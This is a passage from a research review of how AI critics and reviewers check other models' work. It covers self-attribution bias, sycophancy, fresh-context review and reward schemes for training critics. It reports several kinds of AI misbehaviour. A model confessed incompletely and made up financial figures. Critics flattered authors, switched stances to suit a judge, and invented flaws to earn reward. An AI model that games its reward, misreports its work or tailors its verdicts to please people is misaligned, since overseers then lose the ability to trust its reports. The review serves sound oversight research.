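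Khullar and colleagues used short, simple interactions. It is unclear how large the bias would be after an agent had worked on a task for hours, or after it had taken seriously harmful actions that the setup was not designed to provoke.

### A preference for familiar text

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own text when choosing among several. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier research on self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing and linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler mechanism, that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models also favour text from related models.

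Self-preference can be harmless, because a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using questions with checkable answers, and found that most of the harm from self-preference occurred when the model was wrong.

Having a model review its work in a fresh context should reduce self-attribution bias, because it removes the cue that the work is its own. We shouldn't expect it to remove self-preference, which comes from the text itself, and a critic from the same model family may share that preference.

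Differences in severity between reviewers can matter more than any bias for or against their own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents wrote research papers and scored all 117 of them. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by an average of 2.8 points, and there was little sign that agents favoured their own papers. Kimi Code gave every agent high scores and a competitor the highest. A developer who saw only Kimi Code's scores for its own papers might have mistaken its general leniency for self-preference.

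### Fresh contexts, other models and outside checks

The cheapest remedy is to move the answer into a new conversation before asking for a critique. Khullar and colleagues' experiments support this directly, since their models rated the same patches much better in a fresh context. A test of complete reviews was less encouraging. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared four kinds of review by F1 score:

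| Kind of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, with only the text | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| New conversation, with the text and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable. Song originally reported a clear advantage over a single review in the same conversation, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run could not be trusted. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. Song's experiment was unlikely to find much self-attribution bias, because the model had not made the planted errors itself. Khullar and colleagues usually found the bias weak in such cases.

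A model reviewing work in a new conversation can still see the author's justifications for it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every model approved a faulty condition in a program because a comment in the code and the description of the change both said that it worked. The reviewer needs the user's request to tell whether the answer complies, but it doesn't need the author's assurance that it does.

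Another remedy is to have a different model judge the work. This keeps a model from rating its own replies, and it may help with blind spots that the first model can't overcome. In Khullar and colleagues' test on patches, however, a different model could hardly have done better, because the original model already scored 0.99 in a fresh context.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a harder case, in which coding agents had built programs on false assumptions. Ten current models, including GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 programs written by all ten models. Half of the programs were wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's rejection rate for wrong programs was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for correct ones. A different model may make the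 same assumption as the author if it has no more information.

The model that is best at a task isn't necessarily the best at reviewing it. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did at least as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing proofs, but recognised only 37.9% of flawed proofs, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek. Claude was, however, less likely to reject a valid proof. Before using a second model as a critic, developers should measure both how often it misses flaws and how often it rejects valid work.

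Outside checks, such as running the code or looking up a source, have the broadest support. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works when reliable feedback of this kind is available. Such a check can supply information that neither the author nor the reviewer had, but the reviewer has to use it. The code reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* ran the code in only about 8% of their steps.

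### Whether confessions share the bias

OpenAI's models write their confessions in the same conversation as their answers, which is the previous-turn format that produced lenient ratings. Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as a method that implicitly presents the work as the model's own, but they did not test a model trained to confess.

The training might protect against the bias, because it rewards accurate reports about the model's own answers. A similar reward made Shao and colleagues' model stricter about its proofs. But OpenAI's model sometimes failed to confess because it hadn't detected its mistake, and it might have detected some of these mistakes in someone else's answer.

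Researchers could test this by taking answers whose flaws the model left out of its confession and showing them to the same model in a new conversation, presented as someone else's work. If the model then reported the flaws, it had been too lenient in its confession. If it still missed them, it probably lacked the knowledge to recognize them, and honesty training would not help.

Developers could have the model confess what it did and why in the original conversation, and ask a critic in a fresh context whether the answer is correct. Moving every confession to a new conversation would be a poor solution, because the model would lose access to the reasoning behind its answer, which may be the only evidence that it cheated deliberately.

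## Whether a critic can hold no position of its own

A critic that reviews someone else's answer in a new conversation has no work of its own to defend, but it may still have an opinion on the question, adopt the author's opinion, or infer from its instructions that the answer must be faulty. One response is to look for a critic with no position at all.

### Four meanings of "no position"

The phrase can refer to any of these properties:

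- No assigned side: the protocol doesn't tell the critic which verdict to defend.
- No early commitment: the critic hasn't settled on a verdict before reading the answer.
- Readiness to change: the critic gives up its stance when the answerer gives a good reply.
- No view on the subject: the critic has no opinion on the question that the answer addresses.

Developers can guarantee that a critic has no assigned side by leaving one out of its instructions, but they can't guarantee that it is neutral in other ways. Even if they stop it from writing down a verdict too early, its training may still incline it towards one. They can let it change its stance, but they can't ensure that it does so for good reasons. Whether it has a view on the subject depends on the model.

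A critic that is ready to change its answer is easily mistaken for a weak one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" The question contains no argument, so a critic that gives way to it would drop sound objections as readily as mistaken ones. But pushback can also contain evidence, and *BASIL* (2025) warns against treating every change of answer as sycophancy. SycEval, a test described in *PARROT* (2025), counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, and a test of critics needs to do the same. In SycEval's maths and medical questions, most of the changes under pressure were improvements.

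### Criticism from the other side's premises

The idea of a critic with no position of its own is much older than AI. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often questions someone until they have accepted claims that contradict each other. Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, describes this technique, the elenchus, as a cross-examination that tests whether beliefs are consistent. The questioner needs no opinion on the subject, because the other person supplies every premise.

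A critic could expose the bug in `is_sorted` by asking the answerer three questions. It first asks whether the function compares every neighbouring pair, and the answerer says yes. It then asks how many such pairs `[1, 3, 2]` has, and the answerer says two. Finally, it asks how many times the loop runs on that list, and the answerer says once, so the three replies can't all be true.

Nāgārjuna, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of about the second century, made a stronger claim. In verse 29 of the *Vigraha-vyāvartanī*, which presents an imaginary debate, he says that he has no thesis, so the faults his opponents find in a thesis don't affect him. The obvious objection is that "I have no thesis" is itself a thesis. A defender could reply that rejecting a claim doesn't commit anyone to an alternative, just as someone can reject "the number seven is green" without thinking that seven is some other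 colour. *Nāgārjuna's No-Thesis Statement (Vigraha-vyāvartanī 29) as an Absurd Consequence Revisited* reads the verse as an absurd consequence within the debate rather than as Nāgārjuna's own position. If that is right, the verse offers little support for the idea that one can argue without a thesis.

A critique protocol can avoid the puzzle of whether a critic can hold no position at all, because its critic only has to avoid taking a position on the subject. The critic still needs rules of inference. Suppose it objects that an answer has two pairs to check but makes only one comparison, so one pair is unchecked. If the answerer denies that this follows, the critic has to defend the inference.

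A critic also needs a standard of relevance, because long answers contain many small inconsistencies and only some of them matter to the user. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI systems in economic theory, reports on an adversarial checker whose standard was poor. It raised false alarms about mismatched conventions and demanded unnecessary generality.

Even a relevant contradiction doesn't show which premise is false. The answerer could restore consistency by giving up a true premise, and a critic with no view on the subject couldn't object. Such a critic also can't find falsehoods that are consistent with each other. When OpenAI's model made up earnings figures for a California county, it could also have invented a matching total. A critic that relied only on the model's own premises would then have found nothing wrong.

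An experiment on probabilities gives some idea of how much a consistency check can catch. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for the probability of a claim and, in separate requests, for the probabilities that together imply it. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a source is careful, and that the source's claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it isn't. Those answers imply a probability of

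0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

If the model says 60% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

In every model, larger conflicts went with larger errors. The direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the conflict was large as when there was almost none. Some of this is unavoidable, as Potash notes, since two conflicting estimates can't both be right. But consistent answers were also wrong, by an average equivalent to 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The conflict also didn't show which estimate to correct. The direct answer was usually further from the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the implied answer tended to be further off for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

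### Beliefs and persuasion

Even when the protocol lets a model choose its verdict, the model may argue better for one side than for the other. In October 2025, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models about 300 scenarios, five times each, and took each model's most common response as its belief. They then reworded the scenarios and kept the 145 on which all four models stayed consistent.

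The models debated each other in every pairing, with three turns each, and argued both sides of every scenario. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, chose the winner. The researchers used its decisions to calculate Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses. Each model got one rating for debates in which it argued for its belief and another for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, and they also won more often in consultancy when they did so.

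The researchers then had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments that a single model had made for each side. It rated the arguments against that model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opposing case more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and can lead people to tell more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this explanation applies to AI.

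The judge's own opinions may explain both results. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to pick the same side of a scenario whichever models were arguing, with average agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the protocol. The researchers take this as a sign that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often when defending the side they believed, even if they argued no better for it. Using a judge model from another developer, or human judges with known opinions, would help show how much the judge's opinions affected the results.

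The experiment also shows that a model free to choose its stance can easily adopt the judge's. Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs when the researchers left out the description. A protocol that lets a critic choose its stance should therefore withhold the judge's opinions from the critic.

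When debaters took turns, so that the second could reply to the first in each round, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing. A critic always speaks after the answerer, so it may have a similar advantage whatever its own position.

### Criticism that follows the author's opinion

The author's opinion of a text can also influence a critic. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it. They tested five assistants, according to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

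Later measurements suggest that the problem persists. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent assessments of personal stories with their replies to the people who told them. The replies sometimes softened a negative judgment but more often omitted it. In a critique protocol, such an omission would be a missed flaw. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had a model rate chatbots' conversations with people who were making decisions. Across the 30 tasks, the chatbots were rated on average as more flattering and agreeable than neutral, but the researchers found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

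A model that does well on one sycophancy test may do badly on another. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of Syco-bench, which test for behaviors such as taking sides in a dispute and mirroring the user's views. A confidently worded answer may also sway a critic that never sees the author's opinion.

### Critics told to find faults

Telling a critic to look for faults may counteract flattery, but it also suggests that there is a fault to find. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to judge whether code met its requirements, justify the verdict and propose a fix. The models often rejected correct code. The researchers therefore test the proposed fix along with the original code. If a critic claims that the repaired `is_sorted` crashes, but the critic's fix passes exactly the same tests as the code it criticized, the objection has little support.

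Models may differ a great deal in how often they report problems in correct work. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models checked 15 correct database queries for problems. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reported problems in seven of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five, o1-preview in one and o3-mini in none. These are older models, and with so few queries the differences were not statistically significant.

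Telling a critic to attack a claim doesn't guarantee that it will do so well either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a supposed security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute such reports, agreed that the flaw was real, but a single practical test showed that it didn't exist. False reports burden the people who have to check them. According to the paper, curl, another widely used program, permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

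### Attempts to loosen a critic's commitments

A critic that only asks questions seems to commit to less than one that makes claims. In a series of prompts for assessing a document, Chang asks GPT-3 for the document's conclusion, the reasons for it and the evidence for each reason, and then for a rating of each argument from 1 to 10. Chang also asks for opposing reasons, which GPT-3 rates in the same way, and combines the ratings in a weighted sum.

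The questions and opposing reasons may raise considerations that a one-sided critic would leave out, but the ratings and weights still reflect the critic's opinion. The choice of question can reflect it too. "Does the loop compare the last pair?" is effectively a criticism of `is_sorted`, because a critic with no idea where the flaw might be would have to ask about every line.

Another approach is to ask the model to hold its views loosely. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) tested prompts based on several Buddhist ideas, including emptiness, the view that beliefs, goals and values are approximate and depend on context. They used these prompts when giving GPT-4o 100 requests from a safety benchmark, and had another model score the replies. Most of the prompts made the replies significantly safer.

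GPT-4o was responding to harmful requests in this test and had no answer to review, so the result is only indirect evidence about critics. A critic that holds its views loosely might drop correct objections as well as false alarms. Laukkonen and colleagues add that if developers write emptiness into a model's principles, the model should question that principle too. Their point resembles the objection to Nāgārjuna, since the instruction to hold every view loosely is itself a view.

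Some people think a good critic needs views of its own. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, none of whom thought the models of the time could reliably help them think critically. One reason was that the models were too neutral and detached, and individual philosophers called them "bland" and "cowardly". The interviews recorded opinions about usefulness and did not count how many flaws the models found, but they suggest that a critic without a view may have little to offer an expert.

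The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that bias can even be useful in a group. According to their theory, as explained in *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), people who argue hard for their own views and scrutinise everyone else's explore a problem more thoroughly than one neutral person could. This supports using several critics with different views, but not relying on one biased critic, because nobody would be checking its arguments.

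### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a model with no stake in how people respond to its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people leads to sycophancy and unintended goals, and proposes instead a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system with no persistent goals that could drive its actions or plans.

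*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a predictor that is meant to hold no position of its own. Developers first convert the training text into statements and mark most of them as claims somebody made. For example, an author's note that `is_sorted` is correct becomes evidence that the author made this claim, and the predictor estimates separately whether the claim is true. Training rewards the predictor only for how well its probabilities fit this fixed data and how consistent they are. What people do with a prediction never affects the reward, so training gives the predictor no incentive to win their approval.

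LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator", which is similar to pairing an answerer with a critic. The estimator might give a 4% chance that `is_sorted` works for every list. That verdict would be useful, but the judge wouldn't learn from it what is wrong. If the estimator also gave a probability near zero that the loop compares the last pair, that would locate the bug, but a person or another model would first have to think of asking about the last pair.

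This predictor has views on the subject, since it assigns a probability to every statement it is asked about, and it would be useless as a critic if it assigned 50% to all of them. But it is meant to have no reason to prefer one verdict to another. That is a better aim for oversight than having no opinion, because a judge needs the critic's knowledge.

The case for the predictor is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into statements, but no finished method, and their safety argument doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. They report no test of the predictor as a critic. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The summary of an interview with Bengio, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, mentions skeptics who doubt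 that the approach is technically sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### The claim-and-negation test

Researchers could check whether a critic responds to the truth by giving it both a claim and its negation. They would collect statements they know to be true or false and write the negation of each. The critic would receive the two statements in separate conversations with the same instructions, and the researchers would count its objections to each.

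For `is_sorted`, one statement could be "this function gives the right result for every list of numbers" and the other "this function gives the wrong result for at least one list of numbers". The table shows how four imaginary critics might do on 100 such pairs.

| Critic | True statements it objects to | False statements it objects to | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 50% |
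| Objects to half, regardless of truth | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Objects to almost nothing | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Responds to the truth | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The top three critics treat both sides equally and are no more accurate than a coin toss. This is true of any critic that objects to true and false statements at the same rate *q*. It is right about a share 1 − *q* of the true statements and a share *q* of the false ones, so its accuracy is

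((1 − *q*) + *q*) / 2 = 50%.

The judge learns nothing from such a critic. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a statement is false. An objection from the critic in the last row raises the probability that it is false to 80% (odds of 80 to 20), while an objection from the critic in the first row leaves it at 50% (odds of 90 to 90). A fair critic should examine true and false statements with equal care, and as a result should object more often to the false ones.

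A critic that can't tell which statement is true can reasonably treat both equally, provided it says that it can't tell. The researchers should first ask the critic each question directly and use only the questions it answers correctly. If it then objects equally to both statements, the instruction to criticise is a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge.

The test should count only objections that would make the statement false if they were correct. Other objections, such as "You give no evidence for this", may be fair to raise against both a true statement and its negation. Checking objections against a list of known flaws isn't enough, because the list may omit valid ones. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms of scientific papers that matched no recorded flaw. Only 13% were incorrect, while 67% were either real but more specific than the recorded flaws or plausibly valid.

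Asking for probabilities as well would show whether the critic contradicts itself. If it is 90% sure that each statement is false, it gives each a 10% chance of being true, and the two chances add up to 20% instead of 100%. Potash found that current models almost always pass this check when they give probabilities. They may be less consistent when they write criticisms.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) already uses a similar idea to test for sycophancy. It gives models each side's account of a personal dispute and asks whether the person telling the story is in the wrong. A model that says neither person is in the wrong counts as sycophantic. But two people in a dispute can both be blameless, or both at fault, whereas a claim and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

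Wording could distort the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites findings that models' sycophancy varies with whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion, and that formatting changes alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Researchers should phrase each statement in several ways and include equal numbers of true and false sentences containing "not". Otherwise, a critic that merely tends to reject negative sentences might appear to recognize false ones.

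Finally, they could repeat the test with a note from the author expressing confidence in each statement. If the critic in the last row then objected to 55 of the false statements instead of 80, the author's confidence would have caused it to miss 25 more flaws.

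## What a critic should be rewarded for

A critic that objects to true and false statements alike may have learned this from its reward. Developers who train a critic have to turn "good criticism" into a number, and the critic will learn whatever raises that number. Most training methods use one or more of four kinds of reward.

### Four rewards

Let *t* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *t′* be the same for the revised answer. Let *v* be 1 if the critic accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Let *p* be the probability that a judge adopts the critic's verdict. Let *m* be a second critic's score, from 0 to 1, for whether the stated flaws exist.

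Suppose a critic reviews four answers to the `is_sorted` request. Answer A is the repaired function, and answer B sorts the list and compares the result with the original. Both are right. Answer C is the original faulty function, and answer D compares only the first number with the last. Both wrongly return `True` for `[1, 3, 2]`. Under each reward, a bad critic can earn the full four points.

| Reward | Points per answer | A bad critic that earns four points |
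|---|---|---|
| The verdict is correct (discriminability) | 1 if *v* = *t*, otherwise 0 | Accepts A and B, and rejects C and D because they supposedly crash on negative numbers |
| The revised answer is right (helpfulness) | *t′* | Ignores the answer and pastes the same correct function into every critique |
| The judge is persuaded | *p* | Confidently claims that all four crash on negative numbers, to a judge who never runs the code |
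| A second critic confirms the flaw | *m* | Rejects all four because they contain no comments, which is true |

The first critic would mislead anyone who tried to repair C or D. The second answers the task itself instead of critiquing, and a judge would learn nothing from it about which functions work. The third is rewarded for persuading the judge, as debaters are, and that reward is only as good as the judge's ability to check what it is told. The fourth reports a real flaw each time, but one unrelated to whether the function works.

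### Rewarding better revisions

Rewarding a critic for helpfulness is attractive because developers don't have to assess the criticism itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for programming problems this way. Their method, CTRL, leaves the answerer unchanged and gives the critic a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

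Few of an untrained critic's comments lead to a working program, so CTRL starts with imitation. The researchers ran each first attempt on the tests and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If the program passed, they asked for brief praise. If it failed completely, they suggested starting again, and if it failed in part, they included the error message and the failing test. They then trained the critic to write the resulting critiques without seeing the hints.

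In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and training favours those whose revisions score above the group's average. If all the revisions pass or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program, so training concentrates on programs where the critique affects whether the revision passes.

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% by itself and 8.4% after criticising its own work. With the trained critic, it solved 11.8% after one round of revision and 16.2% after five. The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. But on a second set of problems, one round with the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than one round with the untrained critic.

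Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs. Revision broke about 38% of initially correct programs after imitation, but only about 11% after reinforcement learning. The critic's explicit verdicts hardly improved during reinforcement learning. Their F1 score, averaged over programs that passed and programs that failed, rose from 61.2% to 68.6% during imitation, when the hints included the test results, and then only to 69.1%.

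### Adding a reward for the verdict

Xi and colleagues, who presented Critique-RL at the ICLR 2026 conference, found a more serious problem when they used helpfulness rewards on school mathematics. They also kept the answerer fixed, and tried three versions of the reward:

- *t′*, the same reward as in CTRL;
- *t′* − *t*, the improvement over the first answer;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

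The first two produced a critic that was too cautious and left most errors uncorrected, while the third produced one that was too aggressive and made right answers wrong. Each time, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at the other kind. Accuracy after revision stalled, and training could collapse.

The first two rewards rank critiques of a given answer in the same order, because *t* is fixed before the critic starts writing and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking.

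A small calculation shows how the reward can push a critic towards either extreme. Suppose 70% of first answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If it objects to everything, the answerer repairs 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. (The figures are illustrative.) Under the first reward, approving everything earns an average of 0.70, and objecting to everything earns

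0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

so approval is slightly better. Under the third reward, approving everything earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while objecting to everything earns

0.2 × (0.7 × 0.9) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.186.

Neither habit requires the critic to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. CTRL may have been less affected because its first stage used test results to teach the critic which verdicts to give. On problems as hard as CodeContests, where about 92% of first attempts fail, a critic that objects too often also puts few right answers at risk.

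Critique-RL therefore trains the verdict first. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if *v* = *t* and 0 otherwise, and nothing depends on the revision. In Stage II, it earns

*t′* + β₁ × (1 if *v* = *t*, otherwise 0) − β₂ × (drift from the Stage I critic),

where the drift is a measure of how far the critic's word probabilities have moved since Stage I. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in their main text and 0.9 in an appendix, and report that the results are not sensitive to it. With β₁ at 0.2, a right revision after a wrong verdict still earns 1.0, while a right verdict followed by a failed revision earns only 0.2. This leaves much of the work of keeping verdicts accurate to Stage I and the drift penalty.

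The researchers tested the parts separately with a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The critic's verdicts were right 78.7% of the time after Stage I and 82.8% after Stage II. Without the verdict reward and the drift penalty in Stage II, verdict accuracy fell to 77.7%, so training for helpfulness alone left the critic slightly less accurate than it was after Stage I. Removing them lowered the accuracy of the revised answers by less, from 48.6% to 47.3%.

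The next table gives the main results for an answerer and a critic that both have 7 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of right answers after revision, followed by the percentage of correct verdicts in brackets.

| Critic | MATH | School maths (GSM8K) | Algebra, multiple choice (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained by imitation only | 51.8 (67.6) | 78.8 (79.4) | 59.5 (68.7) |
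| CTRL | 53.9 (71.4) | 81.4 (83.4) | 65.0 (71.7) |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 (85.2) | 87.7 (90.4) | 65.8 (78.1) |

The paper's headline figure of 9.02 points is the average gain over using no critic. The average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points, and on AQuA it is less than one point. Xi and colleagues also trained a 7B model to correct itself, using the method that Kumar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. It reached 56.5% on MATH, slightly below the 58.4% for a fixed answerer with a separate critic, but its verdicts were right much less often (72.5% against 85.2%).

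The trained critic's wrong verdicts still limited accuracy. When the researchers used the known answers to decide which solutions needed revision, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. On AQuA it rose by more than 12 points, although some of that gain may come from a second guess at multiple-choice questions.

The verdicts were also much less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Xi and colleagues paired the 7B critic with a 72B answerer on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. The critic's verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for critics trained by other methods. But the answerer got only 21.4% of the questions right, so a critic that approved every answer would have done about as well as those other critics, and one that rejected every answer would have been right 78.6% of the time.

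### Checking that the reported flaws exist

Critique-RL rewards a correct verdict and a good revision, but it never checks the reasons in between. In mathematical proofs, those reasons are most of what a reader wants from a critic. The first version of the proof checker that Shao and colleagues built for DeepSeekMath-V2 earned

1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

where *s* is an expert's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1) and *s′* is the checker's prediction. Inventing flaws therefore cost the checker nothing as long as it predicted the right score.

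The second verifier closes this loophole. Experts read the first checker's analyses and scored them for accuracy, and the researchers trained another model to predict those scores. They then changed the first checker's reward to

(1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*,

where *m* is the second verifier's score for the analysis. Multiplying makes both conditions necessary, whereas Critique-RL adds its rewards, so that success on one can make up for failure on the other. In the four-answer example, the critic that rejected C and D for crashing on negative numbers would lose both of those points. The critic that complained about missing comments would lose all four, because its verdicts on A and B are wrong and the second verifier also asks whether the flaws justify the score.

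With this reward, the average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same, so a test of verdicts alone would have missed the improvement. However, the quality scores came from the second verifier, which the checker had just been trained to score well with, so the true improvement may be smaller.

The second verifier assesses only the flaws that the checker reports. Missed flaws cost the checker reward only if the expert's score reveals them, and experts take longer to score proofs as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labels in three steps:

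1. The checker analyses each new proof many times.
2. The second verifier examines each analysis that reports a problem several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

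In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. Repetition helps when the checker sometimes notices a flaw. If it has a 20% chance each time, eight independent attempts will find the flaw in about 83% of cases. But if the checker can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, no number of attempts will find it. The procedure would label a proof with that flaw correct, and later training would teach both models that such proofs are good.

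The model that writes the proofs must also assess them, and the same two checks apply to its assessment. The proof counts for more of the reward than the assessment, so the model gains most by using its criticism to improve the proof.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. The model wrote and checked its own proofs, starting with 64 attempts per problem and 64 analyses of each attempt. Its complete solutions passed all 64 checks. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. Experts marked the proofs, as they did for the Putnam, so these results are better evidence for the checker than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96.

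Practice at criticism can improve a model's answers in other fields too. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a model both to solve programming problems and to judge solutions correctly. The 4B version scored 59.0 on a coding benchmark, 2.4 points more than a model trained only to solve problems. A model trained only to criticise did worse than one trained only to solve problems.

### Weak critics for strong models

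All these critics have to reach the right verdict, which a critic much weaker than the answerer may be unable to do. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, require only that the critic not mislead. It can tell the answerer to check a boundary case or that a condition is missing, without knowing the answer or identifying the error. On `is_sorted`, "check what happens at the end of the list" would be enough for a capable answerer.

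They first tested this without any training. A strong model answered, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, with a critic that could solve only 40% of the 60 itself. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gained 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 10.5 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

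To measure the harm done by bad advice, the researchers selected individual critiques and reused each one for all of Phi-4's attempts at the same question. A "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "worst" critique had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions Phi-4 answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
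|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Written for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Best, reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Random, reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Worst, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On the science questions, the worst critiques removed the whole benefit. With four attempts instead of 16, they lowered the score from 74.8% without criticism to 68.2%. On IFEval, even the worst critiques were much better than none. This suggests that part of the gain comes from a second attempt, but the experiment had no condition in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique.

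The comparison with no critique also favours the critic, because each criticised attempt uses the strong model twice. Eight criticised attempts still beat 16 plain ones on IFEval, by 88.1% to 77.8%, and on the science questions, by 86.4% to 83.8%. They did slightly worse than 16 plain attempts on the mathematics problems, and four criticised attempts did worse than eight plain ones on the science questions.

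Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. They kept a critique only if it passed two checks:

- the revised answer was correct;
- the critique was relevant and useful as guidance.

The second check removed vague comments that happened to come before a good revision. For each critique they kept, they compared two copies of the strong model working through its original answer, a teacher that could see the critique and a student that couldn't. They then trained the student to bring its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's. If the hint about the end of the list makes the teacher favour `len(xs) - 1`, the student learns to favour it without the hint. The strong model then wrote new answers, the critic reviewed them, and the process repeated, so the critiques addressed the model's current mistakes.

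Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a small Qwen3 model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but fell back to 39.3% by the end. The 42.7% score is the best of ten measurements on the same 121 questions, and the final gain is about one question. Weak criticism clearly helped a strong model learn to follow instructions here, but there is little sign of a lasting gain in scientific reasoning.

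### Critics for agents that use tools

An agent that acts on a person's behalf may be unable to undo a mistake, such as refunding the wrong purchase, so the critic has to catch it beforehand. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to review each action of a customer service agent before the agent carries it out.

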